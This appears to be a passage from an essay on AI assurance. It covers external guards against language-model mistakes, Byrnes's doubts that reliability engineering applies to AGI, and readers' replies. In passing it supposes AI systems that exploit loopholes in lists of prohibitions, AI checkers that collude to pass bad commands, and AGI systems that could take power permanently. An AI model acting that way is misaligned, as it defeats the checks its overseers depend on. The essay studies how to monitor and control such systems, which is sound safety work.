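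Bloomfield and Rushby distrust guardrails inside a language model because these share the model's view of the situation and may share its mistakes. They recommend external checks designed for each application, and want AI companies to provide the connections that other developers need to add them. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, they reported that none of the company and government safety frameworks they had examined by late 2024 mentioned guards, diversity or defence in depth.

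Yang's results partly support this position. The simple rules caught most of what the AI judges missed, but they also missed more than half of the dangerous actions in an unfamiliar area. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves have doubts about guards for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. A guard needs a model of the world in which people can define harm, and an AGI system might reason in terms that don't correspond to that model.

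### Whether reliability engineering applies to AGI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and former physicist at an engineering firm, argues in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that we have none of the knowledge about AGI that engineers have about a system that must work the first time. Engineers know exactly what such a system should do and what conditions it will face. They also understand it well enough to predict test results in detail, so a surprising measurement can reveal something they overlooked.

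Byrnes imagines an AGI system that founds and runs a company as successful as Amazon. Nobody could write a specification for it, because its value would come from doing things that nobody had thought of. In 1994, even Jeff Bezos didn't know how to run a cloud computing business, since no such business existed. The owners therefore could not say in advance which commands a checking module should block.

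One reply is that the specification only has to say what the system must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes answers that a capable system will find loopholes in any list of prohibitions if it follows only the letter. If it follows the spirit, a long list adds little to the instruction "Don't do bad things", and nobody knows how to make a system follow that reliably either. A commenter drawing on Nancy Leveson's work on industrial accidents thinks engineers could still specify the outcomes they want to avoid and the system states that make those outcomes possible. To protect equipment from lightning, for instance, they could specify that it must not be outdoors in a thunderstorm.

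Another objection is that AI will improve gradually, so developers can learn from small failures. Byrnes replies that no safe test can reproduce a world in which millions of AGI systems invent new technologies and could take power permanently. Similarly, a test of a nuclear weapon with one-tenth the yield might go well without showing that the full-yield weapon wouldn't ignite the atmosphere.

Some readers thought Byrnes was asking too much of engineering. One suggested aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as making a language model resist certain kinds of hacking 99.99% of the time in a single application. Byrnes compared this to making a car reliable on a dry indoor track, which helps but doesn't show how it will handle in cold rain. For a module that screens one well-defined type of command, however, test conditions may be similar enough to real use for tests to give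 a useful upper bound on its failure probability.

Byrnes still considers the methods of reliability engineering the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time, and says that researchers must find a way to apply them to AGI, perhaps by specifying its motives instead of its actions.

Another reader, who builds reliable computer networks, was more hopeful about redundancy. If 99.9% of AI systems behave well, they could check one another, much as an institution can be more reliable than the people in it. With three independent checkers, all three would misbehave only once in a billion cases. But copies of one model share the same training and flaws, so a command that one copy wrongly approves may well get past the others. The checkers could also collude, one of the seven conditions Dung and Mai considered.
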